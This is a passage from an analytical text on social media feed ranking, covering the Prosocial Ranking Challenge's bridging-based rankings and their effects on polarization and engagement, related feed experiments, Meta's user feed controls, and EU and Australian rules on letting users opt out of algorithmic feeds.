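The team held a public contest with $60,000 in prize money. Entrants wrote software that could reorder, remove or add posts, and a panel of academics judged the entries. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the judges wanted a plausible theory of how different posts would change an outcome, an effect large enough to detect, and a change that "seems like a good idea". The new feed also had to avoid annoying people so much that they left the study, which discouraged drastic designs.

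Three of the tested rankings came from the contest, and the team chose the other two. Those two use Perspective, a set of text classifiers made by Google's Jigsaw unit, which partly funded that part of the experiment.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | How it judged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts and comments | Six classifiers for constructive qualities |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Reordered posts and comments | The same six, minus scores for hostile qualities |
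| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political 20 percent of posts | A language model looked for posts that defy party stereotypes, such as Texas producing more solar power than California |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about politics and social issues | A language model predicted what both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable and engaging |
| Add News | Added news, up to 15 percent of a day's posts | 95 outlets with high reliability ratings, matched to topics the person had seen |

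Add News drew half its posts from moderate outlets and a quarter each from the left and the right. Diverse Approval was the least settled design. The team changed its rules several times during the experiment, for example to filter out local politics, and didn't systematically check its language model's predictions.

### What counts as bridging

Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that get a good response from people who usually disagree. Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023) points out that giving more weight to bridging means giving less to engagement, but leaves open how much the two conflict. Twitter was an early user of bridging in Birdwatch, where members of the public wrote notes on misleading posts and an algorithm selected the notes that people with different viewpoints found helpful. Wojcik and colleagues report in *Birdwatch* (2022) that the algorithm was better than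 a non-bridging baseline at finding notes that people of different political affiliations valued. X now uses the same principle in Community Notes.

Birdwatch used real ratings from both sides, whereas the Challenge's rankings had to predict a post's effect from its text. Diverse Approval predicted whether both sides would approve of a post, while the two Perspective rankings scored its writing style. Style is a weaker sign of bridging, since a courteous post may still please only one side.

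Uprank Bridging sorts posts by B, the average of six scores: reasoning, personal story, affinity (shared interests or outlook), compassion, respect and curiosity. The version that also lowers toxic posts uses

score = B − ½P − ½T,

where P measures divisive persuasion and T is the average of toxicity, identity attack, insult and threat. P is the average of fearmongering, stereotyping, and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation (treating someone as inferior or an outsider).

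Suppose a nurse writes about a patient who couldn't afford insulin, explains why the price rose, and calls the senators responsible "heartless crooks". The classifiers give the post 0.7 for reasoning, 0.9 for personal story, 0.3 for affinity, 0.8 for compassion, 0.2 for respect and 0.1 for curiosity, so B is 3.0 / 6 = 0.50. The insult and the outrage raise P and T to 0.40 each. The table compares this post with two other invented posts.

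| Post | B | P | T | Uprank Bridging | Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse on insulin prices | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 (first) | 0.10 (last) |
| Neighbour asking why people oppose a bus lane | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 (second) | 0.30 (first) |
| Football result | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 (last) | 0.12 (second) |

The nurse's post drops from first to last, below a post about a football score. The team had planned to count nuance as a seventh constructive quality, but the classifier mostly measured length. Facebook had similarly used length to decide whether a comment was "significant".

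### Changing live feeds from the browser

Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened a feed, the extension intercepted the first batch of posts (50 on X and Reddit) and sent the text to the team's server, which returned a changed list within half a second. Advertisements and pictures without text stayed in place, and posts further down kept the platform's order. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so both groups had the same delay. The two Perspective rankings moved posts an average of about 30 percent of the list, or 15 places out of 50.

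The extension could add posts from outside but couldn't change how the platform chose its own candidates. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes experiments on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build the recommender itself.

More than 250,000 people started a screening survey, and 17,095 installed the extension. The team analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. Software randomly assigned one in seven people to each ranking and two in seven to the control group. The team surveyed participants when they joined, in the week before the election on 5 November, and shortly before the inauguration on 20 January 2025.

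Feeds stayed unchanged for the first two weeks. The Perspective rankings then started on 6 September and the others in early October, except on Facebook, where they started on 21 October. The whole experiment lasted six months, but by the final survey participants had used a changed feed for between three and a little over four months.

The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their plans in advance. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev et al., 2024) lists ten primary outcomes: mental health, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, affective polarization, empathy between parties, political knowledge, meaningful connection on the platforms, other experiences on the platforms, negative emotions and social media use. The team later merged meaningful connection and other experiences into one outcome because both measures came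 from the same questionnaire.

The analysis compared the change over time in a treated group with the change in the control group. If the gap in warmth towards the two parties fell from 40 to 37 degrees in the treated group and from 40 to 38.5 in the control group, the estimated effect would be −1.5 degrees.

### The average effect of the five rankings

Across all five rankings, the polarization index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 49th percentile. The index combines how warmly people feel towards each party's voters, on a scale from 0 to 100, with how comfortable they are having friends from each party. On the warmth scale, the gap between the parties averaged about 40 degrees and fell by 1.5. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the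 change would reverse about two and a half years of that rise.

The 1.5-degree figure is less certain than the result for the index. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1, so it isn't significant at the usual 5 percent level. About half of the change in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own side. Only the other half came from people feeling warmer towards their opponents, and neither half is significant by itself.

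The user experience index worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. It is based on whether people reported that, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, encountered something that affected them negatively, or seen something "bad for the world". The paper doesn't report which answers changed.

Social trust, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant change in well-being, empathy, political knowledge, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Responses to weekly questions inside the feeds, including one on anger and sadness, also showed no effects, though few people answered them.

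With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result would still be about 40 percent. The paper mentions no correction for this. Its estimates imply a p-value of about 0.02 for polarization and 0.002 for experience. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005. At that threshold, the loss of experience is still significant, but the fall in polarization is not.

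That correction is strict when outcomes are related, and four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarization, so the result deserves more trust than a chance finding among ten. All five estimates are also in the same direction, but this adds less support than agreement among independent estimates would. The rankings share one control group, and an unusual shift in that group would move all five estimates together.

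### Results for each ranking

The table's first two columns are in standard deviations and the rest are in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Experience | Facebook | Reddit | X | All three platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* | −0.06 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.26 |
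| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* | +0.06 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 | −0.03 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* | −0.30* |
| Pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* | −0.19 |

The Add News ranking reduced polarization about as much as the ranking that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones, but of the two, only Add News made users' experience significantly worse. On these estimates, anyone who cares about both polarization and experience would choose the bridging ranking. Challenging Stereotypes worsened experience almost as much as Add News and did not clearly reduce polarization.

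Stray and colleagues don't know why those two rankings bothered people. They suggest that news is often unpleasant, that people dislike having their views contradicted, and that replacing political posts may have removed some that users valued. The last explanation doesn't fit Add News, which removed nothing, and Diverse Approval replaced political posts without a significant loss. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team also says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it "didn't really have a user testing cycle". The Wikipedia recruiting tool improved after organisers complained about the first batch, and user feedback might have helped fix some of the irritation here too.

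Raising bridging posts alone had no significant effect on polarization. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, an entry in a library of evidence on platform design, calls this "a single null result". The two Perspective rankings did not differ significantly from each other, so the result doesn't show that lowering toxic posts made the difference. The team chose a sample size large enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations per ranking, more than twice the largest effect it found, so the order of the five rankings could easily change in a repeat.

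### Whether engagement fell

The subtitle's claim fits only X, where pooled time rose by 0.32 minutes a day, about 11 percent of the average. Time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, or about 7 and 11 percent. The changes are small in minutes because participants spent little time on these sites in their desktop browsers, under six minutes a day on Facebook.

The registration defined active time as the sum across all three platforms and treated differences between platforms as a further analysis. This total fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or 2 percent, with a confidence interval from a loss of 0.40 to a gain of 0.03. (The three separate changes add up to a loss of 0.24, a mismatch the paper doesn't explain.) The total number of likes, shares and similar actions didn't change significantly. These results are compatible with no loss of engagement, but also with a loss of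 nearly 5 percent of active time.

The rise in time spent on X came from a minority of participants. When the team excluded everyone who had used X for more than five minutes a week before the experiment, it lost about a fifth of the survey responses. Among the remaining participants, time on X didn't rise and total time fell significantly.

The pooled time figures also seem to describe only two of the five rankings. They match the figures for the two Perspective rankings to within 0.001 minutes, although the other three rankings had different results. On X, the pooled estimate is +0.32 minutes, but the five separate estimates average about +0.13. The comparison method probably explains this. It matches people by the date they joined, the calendar day and the number of days from their start. The control group's days were generally counted from September, when the Perspective rankings started,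 so the three rankings that started in October had almost no control group to match. The pooled survey results used a simpler method and agree with the average of the five.

Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing feed may not be on the Pareto frontier between social benefit and profit. On X, a different ranking increased the time people spent, which supports this conclusion for profit if time is a fair proxy for income. People also liked and shared more, so they probably weren't just scrolling in search of something interesting. The evidence for social benefit is weaker. Each ranking changed all three platforms at once, so the experiment can't show that the changes on X reduced polarization. On Facebook, four of the five rankings reduced time spent, as one would expect if its existing feed were already on the frontier. If user experience is a third aim, no ranking beat the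 existing feeds on every measure, because all five had negative estimates for experience.

Another experiment suggests that alternative rankings don't have to worsen users' experience. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week test with 2,000 Bluesky users around the same election. The researchers built one feed that maximised engagement and another that reduced the influence of unusually active posters and toxic posts. The second feed showed people less toxic content and moral outrage, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. However, the researchers built the engagement algorithm themselves, and it may have been easier to improve on than one that a large company has refined for years.

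### Who took part and what the extension missed

Nearly half of those who installed the extension were no longer in the sample after a week. This can't have biased the comparison, because nobody's feed had changed yet. Later losses could have biased it, since only 3,739 people answered the final survey, but response rates were almost the same in every group, and the team found no sign that the rankings caused particular kinds of people to leave. The volunteers were still unusual. They agreed to let researchers record their social media use for $10 and a chance to win $500, and fewer than 4 percent of those who completed the screening survey ended up in the analysis.

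The extension worked only on desktop computers. More than half of participants said they used social media for over 90 minutes a day, but their measured time on the three sites averaged around ten minutes. They probably saw most content on their phones, in the platforms' usual order, so a full rollout might have a larger effect. People may also have moved some of their Facebook use to their phones when the desktop feed got worse, which the extension couldn't detect.

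About 62 percent of the sample identified with or leaned towards the Democrats. Polarization fell by similar amounts in both parties, but experience worsened mainly among Democrats. Total time fell by 0.69 minutes a day among Republicans and hardly changed among Democrats, though this difference was only marginally significant. A balanced sample might therefore have shown a smaller decline in experience and a larger drop in time. Republicans' scores on a quiz about recent headlines also fell by 0.15 standard deviations, a drop that is not visible in the average for the whole sample. This result needs replication because the team made two dozen such subgroup comparisons, but it runs counter to the project's hope of informing people.

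The largest unknown is how people would change what they post if a platform changed everyone's feed, which a test on a few thousand users can't show. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that debates about whether feeds change individuals' beliefs overlook this effect. Stray and colleagues expect it to help their approach, because journalists and politicians would write more constructively if that brought them exposure.

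Facebook's experience with meaningful social interactions suggests that once a style earns exposure, a campaign can present its attack as a thoughtful personal story, and the classifiers may reward it. The team's announcement calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding", but the experiment didn't test whether they were either. Its better argument is that a ranking can keep running. One-off exercises, such as watching a video or talking to an opponent, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees, but there are doubts about how long the effect lasts and how many people they can reach.

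### A ten-day test on X

The Challenge built on a method that Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used on X in the summer of 2024 and described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Their browser extension used a language model to check political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11 percent of what participants saw.

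Participants had their normal feeds for three days, and then the researchers changed some of the feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, the researchers moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, the treated group got about 11 extra hostile posts a day. Each experiment had its own control group.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. The opposite effects make a chance result less likely, although each estimate was only just significant at the 5 percent level. In short surveys shown in the feed, reported anger and sadness were lower with fewer hostile posts and higher with more. These differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, but had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent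 experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasted.

The 1.5 degrees in the Challenge and the 2.1 degrees in the earlier study measure different things, although Stray and colleagues call them similar. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while the Challenge measured the gap in warmth between the two parties. About half of the Challenge's effect seems to have come from cooler feelings towards people's own side, so warmth towards the other party probably changed by less than one degree. A weaker effect would make sense, because participants in the earlier study had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, compared with about three in the Challenge.

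The two studies also differ on engagement. Piccardi and colleagues first reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, November 2025), found that people whose feeds showed less partisan animosity spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The Challenge found increases in both on X. Both results may be right, since the rankings and durations differed, but it remains uncertain whether X could reduce hostility without people using it less.

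### Who may choose which attitudes to change

These experiments were designed to change how people feel about their political opponents. A critic can object that the researchers had no democratic mandate to do so. Some people have reasons for disliking the other party and would not see warmer feelings as progress. The nurse's post in the invented example is angry because a patient went without medicine, and moving it below a football result involves a judgement about which political speech is acceptable.

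Stray and colleagues agree that their work raises "serious ethical and political questions". They reply that they want to make destructive conflict constructive, not eliminate conflict or enforce consensus. They draw this aim from conflict resolution practice and from theories that treat disagreement as part of democracy. They also see polarization as a threat to trust, tolerance and democratic institutions. They used established survey measures instead of inventing their own.

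This answers the charge that the researchers want everyone to agree, but it is less help in settling who should decide which conflicts are destructive. They acknowledge in a footnote that some research finds little connection between affective polarization and support for political violence or undemocratic behaviour. Their experiment reduced affective polarization slightly and had no detectable effect on support for violence. If the connection is weak, reducing dislike between parties has to be justified on grounds other than preventing violence or undemocratic behaviour.

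Nobody gains the right to replace existing feeds just because those feeds also influence attitudes and their designers were unelected too. The Challenge was more open than Facebook had been in 2018. Its participants agreed to changes in their feeds, and the team published its criteria and classifier weights. But the judges were all academics, and the surveys never asked participants whether they approved of the aim. If a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone, its users would not have consented as the volunteers did.

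Whether a ranking removes posts or only moves them down also matters. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the earlier X experiment, told Northeastern University that the team had removed nothing from people's feeds because "there might be censorship concerns". Two of the Challenge's rankings did remove political posts. Moving a post far down the feed has much the same effect for a reader who stops scrolling before reaching it, but a determined reader can still find it.

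Members of the Challenge team have since worked on recommenders for Bluesky. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes MySky, a feed that builds on the experiment and had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026. Users set the balance between engagement and constructiveness themselves. This largely answers the objection for people who choose the feed, although the designers still define "constructive". During the contest, the team focused on better defaults because it expected that most people would not use controls.

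## Letting users choose: surveys, feed controls and legal defaults

MySky's users set the balance themselves, whereas researchers, editors or executives set it in the earlier cases. Platforms and governments have also taken up the idea of letting users choose. If people disagree about what a feed should favour, each person could have a different feed, and nobody would have to decide for everyone. This assumes that a platform can find out what someone wants and will act on it, and that the consequences fall mainly on the person who chose.

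### Stated and revealed preferences

Stated preferences are what people say they want, and revealed preferences are what their behaviour suggests they want. A feed that ranks by engagement relies on revealed preferences. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026), Trattner, who researches news recommenders, gives an example of how this can go wrong. Someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness spends two weeks reading about it. The results are reassuring and both of them move on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. Trattner adds that people finish a video because they enjoy it, it frightens them or they want to check whether it is true. Watch time can't reliably separate these reasons.

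Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm, but that engagement always falls when they get a chronological one, according to *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026). The companies have a point, because people do misjudge themselves and may ask for more documentaries but never watch one. But a fall in engagement doesn't show that people are worse off. At Aftenposten, readers scrolled less under the personalised ranking, and the researchers counted this as a benefit.

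Researchers can ask people about particular posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered audit of Twitter, now X, that did this. The audit compared tweets selected by the engagement-based ranking with a baseline that put the newest tweets first. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users also didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them.

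That last finding covers only political tweets, so it doesn't show that users would have preferred the chronological feed as a whole. People are also more reflective when answering a survey than when scrolling, and it isn't obvious that their reflective answers should always take priority. Still, the platforms' argument depends on engagement showing what people really want, and here engagement didn't predict how users themselves judged the posts.

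Milli and colleagues then examined what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. The feed would contain less anger, partisanship and hostility towards the other side, but it might also reinforce users' existing views. The invented example below, in which a reader has room for two of the posts, shows how both can happen at once.

| Post | Chance of a click or reply | Reader's rating out of 5 |
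|---|---|---|
| Ally mocks the other party | 30% | 2 |
| Opponent mocks the reader's party | 20% | 1 |
| Ally explains a tax plan | 12% | 5 |
| Ally reports good news about a local clinic | 10% | 4 |
| Opponent explains a tax plan | 8% | 3 |

Ranking by engagement selects the two mocking posts, one from each side, while ranking by ratings selects the two calm posts from allies. The second feed is more pleasant for the reader but includes no opponents. Neither ranking selects the opponent's tax plan, which might have done the most to help the reader understand the other side. A bridging-based ranking might include it, but only by departing from this reader's own ratings.

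### What surveys add to a ranking

Platforms already combine survey answers with engagement. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence after a workshop with experts from industry and academia. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes people more likely to keep using a platform. But platforms could keep even more of their users by adding other signals, including estimates of an item's quality and surveys about individual items.

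This weakens the idea that a company must choose between its income and its users' considered wishes. A post that provokes an angry reply today may also contribute to someone leaving in six months, and a survey can detect the annoyance earlier. But companies still have an interest only in surveys that help retention. A question about whether a post was good for public debate may not predict who stays.

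The review also found that ranking changes can change how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom shift broader attitudes enough for a typical experiment to detect. The small effects in the six-month test of alternative rankings fit this pattern.

Someone also has to decide what the survey asks. Ranking posts by answers to "Was this worth your time?" would promote different posts than ranking them by answers to "Did this help you understand people you disagree with?", and a company's staff may not choose the question that its users would. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues surveyed AI practitioners, crowdworkers and a representative sample of Americans. Practitioners rated the values as less important overall than the representative sample did, and emphasised different ones. The survey concerned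 AI systems in general, so it can't show which questions a social network's users would want, but it is a reason not to rely on engineers' guesses.

### Telling the feed what to show

Surveys influence the ranking for everyone, whereas feed controls let people change their own. By late 2026, Meta's three main social networks let users give direct instructions about what their feeds should show.

Facebook users can add or remove topics in the list of interests the system has inferred for them. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that since October users can also describe what they want in their own words. If they mark a post as "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked. The controls cover the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos.

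Instagram has a similar panel called "Your Algorithm", which lists the topics the system has inferred from a person's activity and lets them add or remove some. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that, in June 2026, the company was considering letting people open the panel by dragging down the home screen, and placing topic controls between videos. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can request changes to their feed by addressing a public post to the algorithm. When Meta introduced this in early 2026, each request lasted three days.

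| Service | What a user can do | How long it lasts | How it combines with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Add or remove topics; describe interests in words | Starts within the same session; no fixed end | Meta combines it with existing signals |
| Instagram | Add or remove topics; reset all recommendations | After a reset, the system starts learning again | Later activity rebuilds the profile |
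| Threads | Ask for more or less of something in a public post | Three days at launch | The system weighs the request |
| TikTok | Adjust topics; filter keywords | Until the user changes the setting | Topic settings don't remove a subject entirely |

The last column matters most, because later behaviour can outweigh a user's instruction if the system treats it as only one factor in the score. Suppose a feed predicts an interest of 0.80 in a disaster video and 0.55 in a local newspaper's report on the council budget. The user asks for fewer disaster videos, and the system subtracts 0.30 from their scores, which puts the video at 0.50, below the budget report. Then a flood hits the region, the user watches several clips about it, and the predicted interest in disaster videos rises to 0.90. The video now scores 0.60 and ranks above the budget report again, although the user never withdrew the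 request.

Some users would be happy with that, since their interests had changed for a few days. Others would think the platform had ignored them. Trattner argues that platforms should distinguish between seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. A "show less" setting could keep adapting, but a pause should last as long as promised even if the user reads a related article. The platform should also say what it will show instead and leave deliberately followed accounts alone, so that a reader could avoid disaster videos without losing the local newspaper.

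Conversational controls make such requests easier to express but not necessarily easier to check. A menu item has a fixed meaning, but a language model has to interpret a request for "fewer upsetting stories", which could mean crime, war or a friend's divorce. Trattner therefore wants the interface to show how it interpreted a request and let the user correct it.

### How many people use the controls

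Cunningham and colleagues found that controls over ranking often have few users. Those users' choices agree well with survey answers and measures of quality. A control can therefore give a platform good information about a small group, who may be more patient or more dissatisfied than everyone else. If the platform used their settings to decide ranking for everyone, it would repeat the problem that Facebook's "Sparing Sharing" proposal was meant to fix, where the most active users had the most influence.

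Adam Mosseri, head of Instagram, said the company was trying to make Your Algorithm "feel more present and useful" and acknowledged that some of its experiments might not work. Moving a control to the home screen may help people who didn't know about it, but not those who don't want to manage a feed.

Some people also leave controls unused because they are content with what they see, while others tried a control, noticed no difference and gave up. Usage rates alone can't distinguish these groups. A platform could do so by randomly varying whether it follows a request strictly or only weighs it against other signals, then asking people a month later whether the feed had done what they asked. Trattner proposes related tests of whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Passing these tests would show that the control works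 as described, but not that it improves anyone's mental health or reduces polarization.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, makes some of these choices a legal right. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to reach and change the setting directly. Article 38 also requires the very large platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling roughly means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

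Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms it covers to offer a feed option that avoids profiling, but that option need not be chronological. It could be a list of the most popular posts in a country, which might be full of the same angry arguments. The Act doesn't give users a general right to reset their recommendations completely. The Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend that resets be permanent and that user feedback have lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary and concern minors.

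European users can easily overlook their right to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling. The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds* notes that European platforms don't have to tell users about it. Platforms can also make the choice hard to keep. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled in favor of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. The court ordered Meta to make the choice last, and Meta said it would appeal.

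The Act also gives very large platforms duties that don't depend on what users choose. Each year, they must assess how their services, including their recommenders, could contribute to "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public debate, fundamental rights or public health. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing the ranking for everyone. An independent auditor checks their compliance. If this duty had existed in 2018, Facebook would have had to consider how rewarding comments might affect political debate, whether or not any user complained.

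Under the EU's Digital Services Act, each company writes its own risk assessment and knows far more about its system than the regulator does, which weakens oversight. The European Commission has also been slow to enforce the Act's rules on feeds. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading check marks, an inadequate advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

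### What Australia proposed and passed

Australia has gone further than Europe in making platforms ask users which feed they want. In *My feed, My Way*, a media release from the Prime Minister dated 8 September 2026, the government said that social media platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. Users could opt in to personalised recommendations or opt out and see posts from the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16, since Australia already bars younger children from having social media accounts.

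The government didn't propose making chronological feeds the default, although some coverage described its plan that way. Rintoul, in *Social media laws*, reports that the draft fell short of what the Greens and safety campaigners wanted, a feed without an algorithm unless the user turned one on. Secomb, in *Anika Wells’ social media algorithm laws questioned*, reports that the government preferred to call its plan a "neutral choice". Rintoul also says that posts from followed accounts would appear in chronological order, but in its release the government specified only whose posts people would see, so a platform might still be able to rank them by predicted engagement.

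The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) was vaguer still. It allowed the communications minister to require services to provide "user empowerment tools", defined as those that let users manage how design features work for them, for example by controlling the kind of content the service recommends. The minister would specify the tools and the services later. The draft required the minister to seek advice from the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, before making several other kinds of rule, but not this one. The minister, Anika Wells, said the Senate could still reject any such rule.

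The draft's definition of a recommender also shows how hard it is to write "turn off the algorithm" into law. A service has a "recommender feature" if it can select material using any information associated with a user's account and display it to that user. A list of followed accounts is such information, so the definition, read literally, covers the feed that people would get after opting out. The choice could still be workable, because the minister can describe the required tool in other terms, but the rules will have to specify which information a platform may use.

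Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026, after the government reached a deal with the Greens that raised maximum penalties to as much as 5 percent of a company's global revenue. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) gives the votes as 36 to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if he wins the next election. The US ambassador warned that vague definitions of harm would push platforms to remove lawful speech. These objections are mainly to the duty to prevent harm, since letting people choose whose posts they see removes nothing from the platform.

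Smalley (2026) writes in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that the law will let users opt out of algorithmic feeds. Users can't rely on the opt-out yet. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the vote gave the minister the power to require the choice, the government is still consulting on the rules, and the wider duty of care has a 12-month transition.

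| | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | At least one feed without profiling on very large platforms | Recommendations, or only followed accounts |
| Prompt | None required | A notification to new and existing users |
| Order of posts | Not specified | Not specified in the government's release |
| Wider duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections | Protect people from serious harm, with extra protection for children |
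| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Law passed; feed rules under consultation |

The rules will also have to determine which feed people get if they ignore the notification. Suppose that of 1,000 users, 250 choose recommendations, 150 choose followed accounts and 600 dismiss the message. The default for those 600 decides whether 850 people get recommendations or only 250, even though users made the same choices in both cases. A platform could avoid this by requiring users to choose before the app opens, but many would then press whichever button was larger or came first. Wells said users would be able to choose "over and over", which helps those who change their minds but could also tire people who have already decided.

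Letting users choose their feed is in some tension with the reason for the law. A review recommended the duty of care partly to move the burden of online safety from users to companies, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), while a feed prompt moves a decision from companies to users. The two can work together if the duty covers harms that people can't reasonably manage alone, but the draft duty was narrow. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argues that it defined safety in terms of harmful content and conduct and was unlikely to reach risks to democracy, elections or media freedom. Australians may have little protection from those risks beyond the choice of feed.

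### What chronological feeds did in experiments

Supporters of an opt-out often assume that feeds without an engagement algorithm would be calmer and less divisive. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Working with Meta during the 2020 US election, they randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to the normal feed or a chronological one for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

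People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The researchers still found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

The result is evidence that a chronological feed won't reduce polarization within a few months, but weaker evidence that ranking doesn't matter. Like Facebook's own tests, the experiment couldn't show how publishers and politicians would adapt if everyone's feed changed. Participants' friends still had the old feed, so the algorithm still partly influenced which posts those friends shared. The experiment also took place on Meta's platforms in 2020, and feeds now contain many more recommendations from accounts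 that people don't follow.

An experiment on X had a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Because users had started with different settings, the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

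Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged more, and their opinions became more conservative on some subjects, including policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Users who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with. Stray and colleagues also note that there was no significant effect on affective polarization.

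The accounts people followed may explain why turning the algorithm on had a different effect from turning it off. The algorithm showed people more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional media, and it led them to follow conservative activists. They still followed those accounts after turning it off, so the chronological feed kept some of the algorithm's influence.

Under the Australian plan, people who opt out will see posts from the accounts they follow. But someone who has used a recommender for ten years may have found many of those accounts through it. Opting out would stop new recommendations, but it wouldn't restore the list that person might have built without them. A platform could help by showing when and how a user came to follow each account, so that the user could remove any that no longer seem worth following.

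The result comes from one country and one platform, X, which has rebuilt its recommender since 2023. Users also weren't randomly assigned to their starting feeds. Those who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may have differed from the majority, and so may have responded differently to a change. The experiment's random assignment shows the effect of each switch within its group, but differences between the groups could account for some of the asymmetry.

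Neither experiment measured the effect of choosing, because researchers assigned the feeds, whereas people will select their own under an opt-out law. Those who dislike recommendations most will probably opt out first and may benefit more than the average participant did. If so, the experiments underestimate how much opting out benefits the people who do it, and would also overestimate the effect on everyone else, who keep the feed they had.

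### Effects on people who didn't choose

Individual choice works best for preferences that affect only the person who holds them. If one user wants fewer football clips and another wants more, separate settings satisfy both. But in many of the conflicts in recommender systems, one person's setting changes what happens to another.

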